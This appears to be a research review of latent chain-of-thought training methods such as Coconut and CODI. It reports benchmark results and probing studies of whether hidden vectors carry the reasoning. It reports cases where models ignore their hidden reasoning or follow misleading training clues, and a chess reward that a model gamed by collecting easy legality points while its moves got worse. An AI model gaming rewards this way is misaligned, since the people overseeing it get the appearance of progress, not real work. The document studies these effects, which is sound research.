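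Shen and colleagues leave the last step out of the teacher's chain. In the egg problem, that step is 9 × 2 = 18. If it were included, the teacher could copy 18 from the text, and its state at the colon would contain little information about the reasoning. Keeping the last step lowered GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%, and dropping the matching term lowered it to 24.5%.

The last column of the table shows what share of the chain's advantage over direct answers each method keeps. The direct answers come from models trained only on questions and answers.

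| GSM8K accuracy | Direct answer | No written steps | Full chain | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual deletion, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| Gradual deletion, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Gradual deletion, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% | 67% |
| CODI, GPT-2 Small | 19.1% | 43.7% | 44.1% | 98% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% | 80% |

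CODI's near-tie with the full chain on GPT-2 is less impressive because the chain itself solves fewer than half the problems. The chains are also short, about 25 tokens of bare equations, so replacing them with six vectors and two markers saves only about 17 tokens. Qwen3-32B's chains on GSM8K are nearly 40 times as long, and these results don't suggest that six vectors could replace them. When Shen and colleagues used chains written in ordinary prose, which averaged 69 tokens for Llama, CODI scored 49.7% and the full chain 54.1%.

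Gradual deletion does not scale reliably. It barely helped Phi-3, and when Shen and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy was 19.0%, compared with 30.9% for direct answers. They deleted 8 tokens per epoch, which removes a 25-token chain in about three epochs, so a slower schedule might have done better.

### Extra computation without content

Both Coconut and CODI give the model extra passes before it answers, and those passes might help regardless of what the vectors contain. Experiments with pause and filler tokens test this. Hao and colleagues report that Goyal and colleagues improved performance on various tasks by inserting pause tokens during pretraining, and that Pfau and colleagues found rows of dots help mainly when the parts of a problem can be solved in parallel. Hao and colleagues also tested Coconut's components separately on GPT-2.

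| Training on GSM8K | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% |
| Answers only, with pause tokens | 16.4% |
| Answers only, with hidden vectors | 14.4% |
| Stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% |
| Stages, with pause tokens | 24.1% |
| Stages, with hidden vectors (Coconut) | 34.1% |

Neither pause tokens nor hidden vectors helped when the model was trained on answers alone. Training in stages helped even without them, and with staged training, hidden vectors scored ten points higher than pause tokens. This is also evidence against the idea that training releases answers the model already had, because extra forward passes and answer-only training should have been enough to bring those answers out.

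A model can be trained to use positions that contain no written reasoning. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies this theoretically on Parity, the problem of determining whether a count is odd or even. Its training scheme removes the reasoning steps over log₂ k stages, where k is the number of relevant digits, and replaces them with padding tokens that the model can use as scratch space.

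### What the vectors contain

Shen and colleagues converted CODI's vectors into words using the model's own vocabulary. When CODI answered correctly, the intermediate result was among the top five words in 97.1% of problems with one intermediate result, and in at least 75% of problems with up to three. Six vectors with five words each give up to 30 candidates, so some of these matches could be accidental.

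*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) provides stronger evidence from small transformers trained with CODI. The task is to start with a number and repeatedly multiply by the next input, add 1 and take the remainder after division by 50. With two such steps, probes could read the intermediate value from the vectors. Liang and Pan then swapped hidden states between pairs of problems that had different intermediate values but the same last input. The swap changed the answer to that of the other problem in 90.1% of cases at the marker just before the vectors, 80.1% at the first vector and only 0.5% at the fifth. So the model computes the intermediate value early in the sequence of vectors and uses it.

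Both intermediate values were usually readable with three steps, but only the last one or two were with four or more. Increasing the number of vectors to 20 didn't help.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much information each step loses. For example, multiplying by 25 and taking the remainder after division by 50 always gives 0 or 25, so the result shows only whether the earlier value was odd or even. A model can often do well on such a task by tracking only the last few steps. If the divisor is a prime number, each step preserves everything about the previous value, and this approach fails. On sequences of up to 32 numbers, CODI scored 91.1% with a divisor of 48 but 8.7% with 41, a prime, while written chains scored 100% on both.

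### Right answers that ignore the question

Coconut's best-known success is on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle states which made-up categories belong to which others and asks which of two categories an individual belongs to. In Hao and colleagues' tests, Coconut scored 97.0% using 14 tokens, while a written chain scored 77.5% using 49 and direct answers scored 76.7%. They attribute Coconut's gain to a search that considers several paths in parallel. But the staged training scored 95.5% without any vectors, so the vectors can't be the main reason for the gain.

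In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) changed one link in each puzzle so that the other category became correct, then measured how often models that had solved the original switched to the new answer. A model trained to write chains switched 72.5% of the time, compared with 16.6% for Coconut and 3.8% for CODI. During two of Coconut's training stages, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while the switching rate fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. General confusion about edited puzzles doesn't explain these failures to switch, because in a control test late in training, accuracy was 96.8% after edits that preserved the answer and 20.9% after edits that changed it.

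Llama 3.2 1B showed the same decline when trained with Coconut. By the end of training, replacing every hidden vector with noise changed none of its answers.

The answer format may be part of the cause. Jin and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Coconut on two versions of GSM8K, one with two answer options and one with open answers. As training went on, noise in the vectors had less effect in the two-option version and more effect in the open version. A good score on a two-option task is therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning, though the vectors do seem to contribute to the answer on open arithmetic.

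*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) added misleading clues to the training data for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. A Coconut model trained on this data scored nearly 100% when the clue favoured the right answer, 13% without clues and almost 0% when the clue favoured a wrong answer. The share of errors due to the clue rose from 20% to nearly 100% in the second epoch, when training introduced the hidden vectors. The vectors may not have caused this rise, because a second epoch of ordinary chain-of-thought training on the same data might also have increased the share.

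Supervising the intermediate steps seems to reduce the problem. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a training signal for each hidden step and reports more stable training. Jin and colleagues found that a similar change made Coconut more responsive to edits in its later stages.

### Later and larger models

Most of these experiments use models of a billion parameters or fewer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces Coconut and CODI on Qwen3-4B. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained the larger Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves with Coconut-style vectors, followed by reinforcement learning. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61% during reinforcement learning, compared with 52% for a version that reasoned in words, but the quality of the moves did not improve.

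The content of the vectors made no detectable difference. Replacing them with noise, or with one fixed vector for every position on the board, left the share of legal moves unchanged before and after reinforcement learning. Only exact zeros cut it sharply, to 1% before and 9% after. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement is in the model's weights, not in anything it computes in the vectors.

Looped models, which run their layers more than once per token, also do more computation without writing more text. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) compares two models that run their layers twice, one of which also writes a chain of thought. That model scored 2.7 to 26.9 points higher on five reasoning benchmarks, so hidden computation at this scale adds to written reasoning but doesn't yet replace it.

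### Rewarding shorter correct chains

Reinforcement learning can shorten chains without hiding them. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several chains for the same question and scores each against the others. As Kshirsagar sets out, a chain with reward rᵢ has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then makes the tokens in chains with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the other chains less likely. To encourage shorter chains, a developer could give a wrong answer a reward of 0 and a correct answer a reward of 1 minus 0.001 for each token generated.

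Suppose the model writes four chains for the egg problem.

| | Chain 1 | Chain 2 | Chain 3 | Chain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct: tokens | 40 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| All correct: advantage | 1.21 | 0.61 | −0.40 | −1.41 |
| One wrong: tokens | 40 | 100 | 200 | 20 (wrong) |
| One wrong: advantage | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.35 | −1.71 |

When all four answers are correct, they differ only in length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns a small length penalty into a strong push toward short chains. When one is wrong, correctness matters more than length, and training reinforces even the 200-token chain. Training therefore pushes for brevity mostly on questions the model already solves reliably, where this should do the least harm.

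The reward has to depend on correctness first. Kshirsagar's first chess reward gave points for legal moves as well as good ones, and the model earned the easy points for legality while its moves got worse. Brevity is even easier to achieve than legality, so rewarding short wrong answers would encourage quick guesses. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also surveys a related method, training on pairs of preferred and rejected chains chosen to balance brevity and accuracy.

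GRPO can only reinforce chains that the model already produces some of the time, so at first it will probably favour short solutions within the model's existing ability and drop checks that don't change the answer. Longer training could also teach the model to do more work per token, but we would need the test to detect that. GRPO is poorly suited to hidden vectors because it works by changing the probabilities of written tokens. Kshirsagar cites two groups whose hidden-reasoning models gained little or nothing from reinforcement learning.

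### How close researchers have come to the test

No one appears to have run the full test on one model. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (Yu, 2024) comes closest. Using problems such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, Yu probed the last prompt token in a Mistral 7B model trained by gradual deletion and in Qwen2.5-72B, which had no such training and was told to answer directly.

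In Mistral, the intermediate results appeared one after another in successive layers. On five-step problems, Mistral ran out of layers before it finished. In Qwen, the probes found the first value and the final answer but almost none of the values in between, and Yu suspects that Qwen guesses the answer based on its training.

| Correct direct answers | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps | Five steps, equations reversed |
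|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained | 78.2% | 31.9% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 99.8% | 83.2% | 65.2% | 14.9% |

Qwen's accuracy is too high for guessing, since the answers range from 0 to 19. It may have computed each value while reading the equations, at positions that Yu didn't probe. Reversing the order of the equations would prevent this, and doing so sharply lowered Qwen's accuracy. Liang and Pan found this pattern of computing while reading in a small transformer they trained on answers alone, where each intermediate value was readable at the next input.

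Other studies cover parts of the test. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) compares checkpoints of models that choose actions, and finds that ordinary training on written chains also improves the actions they choose directly from the prompt. It doesn't examine hidden states, and leaves open whether hidden reasoning improves. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) compares hidden states in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with and without reasoning training. It finds that the training reorganises how these states change over a chain, and that transplanting these dynamics into the original models improves their results on hard problems. It doesn't track when the answer becomes readable from them.

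Dalton gave each version of Olmo-3-7B the chains that the other versions had written for addition problems, to separate the ability to write a good chain from the ability to use one. All versions did about equally well when given the same chains, and all did best with chains from the fully trained version. Later training seems to have improved the model's chains more than its ability to use them.

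The most direct way to complete the test would be to repeat Yu's measurements on the original Mistral 7B, before the gradual deletion, with probes at every token of the problem. Yu reports that models of this size can hardly solve multi-step problems directly without special training. If the probes also found no intermediate results in the original model, the training must have built the computation.
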